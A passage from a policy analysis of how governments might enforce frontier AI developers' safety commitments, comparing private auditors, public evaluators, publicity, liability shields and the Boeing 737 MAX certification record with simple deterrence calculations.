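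The private evaluators that companies hire under the EU's code of practice cannot directly trigger a restriction. A panel of independent scientific experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, but companies don't hire these experts.

### When approval comes before release

A government that approves models before release, as the MONITOR Act proposes and the Trump administration already does in practice, can punish a developer by delaying approval. If approval depended on verified test results, a developer could no longer gain a month by skipping the tests, because it could not release the model until it had run them.

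The current federal system is a less predictable threat. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Developers can't adjust to a rule they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because of its risks or for political reasons.

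This uncertainty also affects the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to that deadline and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. A company that missed the deadline would therefore owe no fine under the accord, but it might worry about how the administration would treat its next model.

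The July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit such informal pressure. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Developers would know the procedure and could contest an order, but officials could no longer demand smaller changes by threatening a delay on those grounds.

### What a verifier could trigger

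The July text links private verification directly to suspension. If a very large developer's IVO determined that a model fell short of the required level of safety in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one.

The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made its determination. An IVO afraid of losing its client could keep asking for more tests without reaching a conclusion. The bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so an IVO that delayed would mainly risk its licence. Officials could reduce the temptation to delay by requiring IVOs to report serious warning signs immediately, even before they knew what the signs meant, but this would lead to more false alarms.

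The separate auditor that checks compliance with the framework would have no such duty to refer. Officials would receive its findings in a redacted report, up to 30 days after the developer did. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could then ask a court to order the developer to comply, for example by running the missing tests. For most broken promises, such an order seems more useful than a suspension, because it corrects the violation without requiring an imminent catastrophe or shutting down the whole service.

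### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity is much cheaper than a suspension, and in workplace safety it has had surprisingly large effects. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers with large fines for safety violations. Its regional offices generally issued one when the fines exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000.

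Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect of the press releases. A factory with a $41,000 fine is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but the first was much more likely to appear in a press release. Johnson therefore compared other nearby workplaces in the same industry after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Any sharp difference between the two groups was probably due to the publicity, because the fines were almost the same.

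After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers were responding to the risk that workers might demand higher pay for dangerous jobs or look for work elsewhere.

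Frontier developers also depend on skilled staff who could work for a competitor, so publicity about a broken safety promise might affect these developers similarly. But the figure of 210 inspections won't apply to AI. One OSHA press release could influence many employers, some of whom may have paid little attention to safety inspections before. A report on one frontier developer could influence only about four others, and they probably already follow news about their rivals.

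The wording of the announcement also matters. OSHA named the employer and described the violations in its own press release. In Illinois, the developer writes the summary of its own audit, so it could call skipped tests a "scheduling deviation" and mention them only deep in the document. The state could instead ask the auditor to write a short public statement of each material deviation. A lenient auditor would still understate the deviations, but the statement would need no lawsuit or fine, so it could work even when the chance that the state acts, *s*, is close to zero.

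### Fraud and pollution

Publicity can cost a company far more than a fine, but the loss depends on whom the company has harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Fines and other legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The estimated reputational losses were more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. They were calculated as the fall in each company's share value, minus the expected legal penalties and the part of the fall that reversed the earlier inflation of the share price.

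For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the fraud came to light, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation. The last figure includes sales the company would lose and higher borrowing costs. Because the researchers calculated it as a remainder, it could also include other bad news investors learned at the same time, such as the managers' incompetence.

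The results for pollution were very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties and clean-up would cost them. There was little sign of a separate loss of reputation.

The most likely explanation is that customers and investors act to protect themselves. Investors who discover that a company falsified its accounts stop trusting its other figures and demand a higher return before lending it money. By contrast, a paper mill's customers get the same paper even if the mill polluted a river. The two studies cover different companies and use different kinds of evidence, so comparing them doesn't prove this explanation. The explanation also fits Johnson's results, since workers whose employer endangers them can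 leave or bargain for higher pay.

If frontier AI follows the same pattern, a security failure that exposed customers' data would damage a developer's reputation much more than skipping a test for biological weapons risks, because the people most at risk from such weapons are mostly not its customers. With a $1 million fine and a reputational loss close to zero, as for pollution, *F* would remain close to $1 million plus legal costs.

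Lying about the tests could be more expensive. Suppose a false statement about safety raised a developer's market value by $500 million. If the average from the fraud study applied, the developer would lose that $500 million when the lie was exposed, plus about $1.4 billion from the damage to its reputation. Nobody knows whether investors would react that strongly to a false safety statement. They would have more reason to if they thought the company might also be lying about its finances or how well its models work. A verifier that compares a developer's public statements with its internal records, as the New York bill requires, would therefore be looking for the kind of violation investors are most likely to punish.

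### Benefits in court

A state can also reward verified developers and withdraw the reward from those that break their promises. Connecticut is trying a modest version of this. Weil describes a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but would not fully protect them from liability. The early version of California's SB 813 went further by presuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

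Such a benefit could be worth a lot to a developer that expects to be sued. Suppose lawsuits would cost an uncertified developer $200 million a year on average, and a certificate reduces this by a quarter. The certificate is worth $50 million a year, so losing it for two years costs $100 million. If auditors find half of violations and truthfully report 30% of those they find, and every such report leads to a two-year loss of the certificate, the expected loss from a violation is $15 million. That is enough to deter a violation that would gain the developer $10 million, even if the attorney general never sues.

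The calculation depends heavily on the verifier's honesty. A certificate worth $50 million a year gives the developer a stronger reason to shop for a lenient verifier. If the share of truthful reports fell from three in ten to one in ten, the expected loss would drop to $5 million, and the violation would be profitable again. The certificate's legal benefit is also small if injured people rarely win their cases. It adds little in a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, who could never pay most of the damages anyway. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, which would make any legal benefit more valuable.

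#### How a shield can reduce care

A legal benefit can make developers comply with their frameworks while making them less careful. Weil argues that a developer facing full liability has reason to reduce risk by any cost-effective means, whereas a liability shield gives it reason to do only what earns the shield.

Suppose a certifier requires better access controls but has never considered a new kind of monitoring that would cost $5 million and reduce expected damages by $20 million. A developer that would have to pay those damages would buy the monitoring. If a certificate removes all liability, the monitoring saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't buy it. With Connecticut's milder kind of benefit, the developer might still expect to pay three quarters of the damages. The monitoring would then save $15 million, so the developer would buy it. In this example, the certificate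 discourages the monitoring only if it removes liability for more than 75% of expected damages.

In the view of the Institute for Security and Technology, developers face consequences for breaching their other duties because they can be held liable. A complete shield would also remove that liability, and in exchange the public would get a certificate that may not cover the most important risks.

Developers have little reason to pay for a voluntary audit like California's if it brings them no legal benefit. A partial benefit could persuade a developer to hire a verifier while leaving the developer responsible for much of the harm it causes. The early version of SB 813 would also have let injured people challenge the presumption of care, but the company would have held most of the evidence they needed.

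Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in harm, the developer could owe an additional $500 million. This would make developers liable for risks that seldom lead to a lawsuit, but courts would have to estimate a probability that even specialists dispute. A verifier's report could help them if the developer had not narrowed the audit to avoid producing such evidence.

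A legislature could limit a developer's legal protection to the risks that the verifier examined and cancel it if the developer withheld relevant records. A developer that hid a failed test would then risk losing its protection in the lawsuit where it most needed it. Developers would also have a reason to ask for a broader audit, because the protection would not cover any risks they left out.

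## When delegation raises compliance and when it lowers it

A state could also check developers' frameworks itself, using public inspectors who have no client to please. But a small agency can't examine every developer every year, and patchy public inspections may deter fewer violations than mediocre private audits. The better choice depends on how much inspection the state can fund, and on whether its officials can still judge an audit once they stop doing inspections.

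### One public budget, spent two ways

Suppose a state can afford to inspect one of the five frontier developers each year, so each has a 20% chance of an inspection (*a* = 0.2). The inspectors find 60% of violations (*d* = 0.6) and report all of them (*r* = 1), and the state penalises half of what they report (*s* = 0.5). Multiplying these gives *p* = 0.06.

Now suppose the state spends the same money on reading reports and going to court, and requires every developer to pay for a yearly private audit (*a* = 1). The auditors find only 40% of violations, perhaps because they get less access than a public inspector could demand. If the state still acts on half of the reports, *p* is 0.2 × *r*. Delegation then deters more than public inspection as long as auditors truthfully report more than 30% of what they find.

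That threshold is low, but *s* may not stay at 0.5. Officials who no longer inspect developers may lose the ability to understand an audit report or defend its findings in court. If *s* falls to 0.2, *p* is only 0.08 × *r*, and auditors have to report more than 75% of the violations they find. These inputs are also illustrative.

| Arrangement | *a* | *d* | *r* | *s* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
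| Public inspection of one developer a year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Private audits, lenient auditors | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Private audits, mostly honest auditors | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Mostly honest auditors, state loses expertise | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Lenient auditors, state loses expertise | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Public inspection of all five developers | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

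The smallest penalty that deters is about 17 times the gain under public inspection, and it rises to about 42 times when auditors are lenient and the state has lost its expertise. A state that could afford to inspect all five developers would do better than any private audit in the table. To do better than mostly honest auditors, it would have to inspect at least four of the five.

An inspector who visits a developer once every five years could also review the records from the four years between visits, so that every violation eventually came under inspection. But with the same number of working days, the inspector could spend only a fifth as much time on each year's records. By the time of the visit, the developer might also have retired a model used in the earlier years, and the people who tested it might have left.

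Because developers pay for the audits, a state that could read five reports at little expense might also keep its own inspector. If the inspector and a lenient auditor find violations independently, *p* rises to about 0.11, nearly double its value with either alone. Delegation therefore lowers compliance mainly when it causes a decline in something else, such as the state's own inspections or its staff's knowledge.

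### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) makes the fullest argument for delegation. Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to turn goals like "safe" into precise requirements. Leaving that work to industry is also a problem, because private companies would decide how much risk the public should bear.

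Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every AI company has to hire one of these regulators, which can set requirements for the company and, if the government authorises it, collect fines. The regulators are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how strict they are, because any regulator that misses the government's target risks losing its licence.

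Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license these companies according to a general standard, such as whether their methods justify high confidence that a model doesn't give attackers significant new help. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and make the standard more specific as they learned from the first applicants. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own rules, whereas these testing companies would have to show that the rules work.

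Private regulators could attract people governments struggle to hire. An engineer who has built safety tests at an AI company could leave to start a testing company, with investors sharing the risk. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the same engineer would invent as much in a government job, because public agencies are poor at taking the financial risks that new technology requires. Private regulators could also change their tests without waiting for a legislature to act.

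Speed may be a weaker argument for delegation than it looks. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe how China quickly turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests through a government-authorised standards body. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. Nobody yet knows how well these tests work, and China's government has more power over its companies than a democratic one would. Still, a public body can evidently write detailed technical rules quickly.

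Hadfield and Clark also expect delegation to save public money, since developers would pay for the regulators' services and the government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so supervising regulators instead would save little. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. A state can also charge developers fees for public inspections, so making industry pay isn't a reason to choose private verifiers.

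A more convincing advantage is that one private regulator can serve several governments at once. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems by different methods, and each country licenses the ones whose methods it trusts. A company can then satisfy several countries by hiring one regulator. Similarly, one verifier could examine a frontier developer for California, New York and Illinois in a single visit, while three public agencies might each repeat the work.

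Later versions of the idea give developers more choice. Weil describes a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision and calls it private governance. Fathom turned it into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government still sets the outcomes and licensed organisations still compete to verify them, but companies opt in to earn public trust and "legal clarity".

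A voluntary scheme lowers *a*. If three of the five developers opt in, the average chance of an audit is 60%, and auditors have to report more than half of what they find to match the public inspector in the first example. The two developers that stay out, which may well have the most to hide, face no audit at all.

Every version relies on a government that can tell good verifiers from bad ones, and Weil objects that this is circular. Hadfield and Clark think delegation could reduce governments' need for their own technical experts and steady oversight funding, but they accept that some need would remain.

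### Paying auditors to catch violations

If good auditing costs more than careless auditing, the government may have to reward it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which paying auditors for each violation they catch fails. That method seems the obvious one because the government spends nothing unless auditors find something.

The model contains 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The investment costs the auditor one unit of profit. A company can see which kind of auditor it has before deciding how to behave. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good.

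Companies then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

With a poor auditor, two safe companies earn 49 units each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. But a safe company with an unsafe rival loses the race and finishes with a loss of one unit. A company that expects its rival to be unsafe will therefore be unsafe too, although both would earn more if both were safe. With a good auditor, a safe company earns 39 units even against an unsafe rival, and safety is more profitable whatever the rival does.

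Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay auditors. A bounty pays an auditor 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Their "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor 1.2 units from the start, but the government takes the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns on average under each scheme.

| How companies behave | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
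|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When auditors earn a bounty for catching companies that cut corners, good auditors always earn less than poor ones. A larger bounty would help only briefly. Companies behave well when they see a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounties and stops investing in audit quality, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the simulation, where auditors and companies learned by copying whoever was doing better, the bounty had almost no effect on safety.

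The vigilant incentive made companies safer. When companies behave well only with a good auditor, that auditor keeps its payment and earns 0.2 units, while a poor one must return its payment. Many, but not all, auditors in the simulation therefore became good. Where companies had become safe regardless of their auditor, a poor auditor could keep the full 1.2 units without doing the work. Some did, and unsafe behaviour returned for a while.

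The vigilant incentive works only if somebody discovers the unsafe companies that the auditor missed. Suppose the government discovers only one in ten of the unsafe companies that get past a poor auditor. The auditor keeps its payment nine times out of ten, so the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of good work. If good work costs an auditor an extra $1 million a year, the government would have to offer more than $10 million, or a little over $2 million if it discovered half of the unsafe companies.

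The model also assumes honest auditors, who miss violations because they lack good tools and never to please a client. It therefore models *d* and has little bearing on *r*. In a published version, Bova (2024) reports that the benefits were weaker with only about ten AI companies, which is still twice the number of frontier developers.

Bova and colleagues also replaced the private auditors with a government inspector who was equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The inspector made all companies safe in the situations where society would want them to be, which the auditors had not done. The researchers still prefer private auditors under uncertainty, because the inspector also slowed companies down when the risks were low enough for speed to be worth more. But they add that such overregulation matters little when an accident would greatly harm outsiders. Frontier AI laws are mainly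 about such harm, so the model seems to support public inspection for them, if the state can match the auditors' skill.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

American aviation shows how much an agency can miss in work it delegates. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let private designees carry out some of the required checks on new aircraft. In 2005, it gave manufacturers such as Boeing more authority to do this work themselves, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's designees were its own employees, but their job was to represent the FAA.

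The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators found that the plane's new flight control software, MCAS, had contributed to both crashes.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing struggled to balance oversight with their own certification work. The OIG also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make its employee designees independent enough. Almost two years after the second crash, the FAA still had limited engineering resources and did not thoroughly oversee these designees, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal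 Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

The House committee's Democratic staff found that some designees had noticed important problems and raised them inside Boeing, but had not properly informed the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that in one case from 2016, a designee's concerns never reached the agency and did not lead to adequate design changes.

In a survey that the committee cites, 54% of employees in the FAA's certification branch said that the agency did not delegate work appropriately, and 56% thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

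The FAA was also slow to punish Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, over problems such as badly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. The FAA settled them for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if Boeing failed to improve. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion. In 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that Boeing had not met some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not demanded any of the extra money.

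Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with the agency's rules. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules must be flawed. The same objection applies to compliance audits of AI developers when the framework they are audited against is weak.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to delegation. The watchdog acknowledges that the FAA had an excellent safety record before the crashes, and the agency had used designees for much of that time. Without them, it would have needed many more engineers, and on the same budget it might have examined less of each plane. Hadfield and Clark, who cite the 737 MAX as a warning for their own proposal, blame underfunded oversight.

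Private AI verifiers would also be more independent than Boeing's designees, who relied on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. A verifier's staff may want to keep the developer as a client, but they work for another company and their careers don't depend on the developer's managers. We should therefore expect *r* to be higher for AI verifiers than at Boeing. The FAA's trouble understanding Boeing's assessments is more relevant to AI, because any agency that mainly reads other people's work could have the same trouble, whoever employs those people.

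#### How the FAA took work back and returned it

After the second crash, the FAA withdrew part of Boeing's authority. In 2019, FAA inspectors took over the final safety check that each 737 MAX needs before delivery. In 2022, they did the same for Boeing's 787 because of production problems. Congress passed a bipartisan law in response to the crashes. The FAA accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations, but the watchdog still lists two as open.

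Boeing got its authority back gradually. From September 2025, its staff and the FAA's inspectors alternated weeks doing the final checks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that both groups had reached similar findings and that Boeing could resume all of the checks (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

These checks cover finished planes, but the problem with MCAS was in the design and in how Boeing assessed it. So similar findings on finished planes are weak evidence that Boeing's designees would now tell the FAA about a dangerous design.

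Alternating public and private audits is a good way for an AI regulator to test a delegate. Every few years, public evaluators could audit a developer themselves and compare their results with the private verifier's. This would keep up the state staff's skills, and a verifier whose findings were much milder would have to explain the difference. The FAA could take checks away from Boeing only because it had inspectors who could do them. A state with no evaluators of its own would have to choose between a verifier it distrusted and no audits at all.

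### False assurance

Introducing audits can weaken enforcement even in a state that never inspected developers. Developers already face some scrutiny from employees, journalists, customers and officials, who may look less closely if a clean audit report persuades them that someone else is watching.

Suppose that before any audits, such outsiders expose enough violations for 10% of them to end in a penalty. The state then requires yearly audits, but the auditors are lenient, so the audits lead to a penalty for only 6% of violations. If the outsiders relax and their scrutiny now leads to a penalty for only 3%, the total chance of a penalty falls from 10% to about 9%. With mostly honest auditors, it would be about 20% despite the weaker outside scrutiny.

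A clean audit report could give outsiders sensible reasons to scrutinize a developer less. An attorney general with few lawyers will probably investigate a developer with a clean report last. A journalist who hears that a developer skipped a test may drop the story after reading that an independent auditor found no material deviation. A bank that buys access to a model may decide it doesn't need to run its own tests.

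Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible drawbacks of audits. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this risk. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. None of this shows how much scrutiny AI developers would escape after a clean audit, and the reduction could be small.

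A careless report from a well-known accounting firm or a respected AI laboratory could do more damage than the pollution audits in Gujarat, because readers would have better reasons to trust it. Nobody trusted the Gujarat audits, so they wasted money but probably reassured few people.

Audits can also increase outside scrutiny. A published report gives journalists and former employees specific statements to check. If an auditor writes that a developer ran all of its promised tests in March, an employee who knows that it skipped one can dispute that claim. This works best when the report lists which models, dates and promises the auditor examined, and which it did not. A simple certificate that a developer is "verified" gives readers nothing specific to check and can lead them to assume that the auditor looked at everything.

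Back-checks of developers with clean reports would reduce the risk further, because a clean report would no longer rule out a state inspection.

### Government evaluators

With only five developers to review, a government could employ the evaluators itself, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes. On the earlier estimate of 150 specialist-months a year, the reviews would take 12 or 13 full-time specialists. At $1 million each, they would cost about $12.5 million a year, plus computing. That isn't much more than the $5 million to $10 million a year that a California agency expected to spend just on overseeing auditors under an early version of AB 1405, though that bill covered many other AI systems.

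In the first example, public inspection of all five developers gave a *p* of 0.3, while private audits could not raise *p* above 0.2 even if the auditors were perfectly honest. This result depends on public inspectors being more skilled and more honest than private auditors, and critics of government evaluation doubt both assumptions.

Pay is the most immediate difficulty, because few governments could pay an evaluator $1 million a year. An agency that offered much less might still attract some people who value public service or want experience that few other jobs provide. But it might lose them to developers after a year or two, and evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid offending it. If the agency were left with less experienced staff who found only 30% of violations, *p* would fall to 0.15, below the 0.18 for mostly honest private auditors.

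Public inspectors may also be less honest than the example assumes. The House committee described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. If public evaluators reported only 60% of the violations they found, *p* would again be 0.18, no better than mostly honest private auditing.

Governments also have political reasons to judge developers unfairly. An administration could tell its evaluators to overlook the failings of a company that supports it, or to search harder for failings at one that has criticised it. It could achieve much the same by cutting the evaluators' budget. Officials can also pressure private verifiers by threatening their licences, but a verifier with clients in several countries could more easily resist one government.

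Some protections against political pressure are fairly simple. A legislature could appoint the head of the evaluation office for a fixed term, fund the office through fees that an administration can't withhold, and require it to publish its findings about every developer at the same time. These measures would not solve the pay problem, but the office could hire university specialists on short contracts for the hardest tests.

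A government could also divide the work between public and private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and Gandhi (2024) draw on nine auditing regimes to ask which parts of an AI audit public bodies should carry out and how much capacity they would need. Tests for biological weapons risks seem well suited to public evaluators, because governments already hold secret information about such weapons and may not want to share it with a private company. Private auditors could check test logs, release records and security, because accounting and security firms already have much of the experience needed.

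Public evaluators and private auditors would then both know a lot about the same developer. If the evaluators found a dangerous ability that the developer's records did not mention, they would have reason to question the auditor's clean report. If officials cleared a model for political reasons, the auditor might have read internal test results that contradicted their decision, and could report those results if the law let it publish without the officials' permission.
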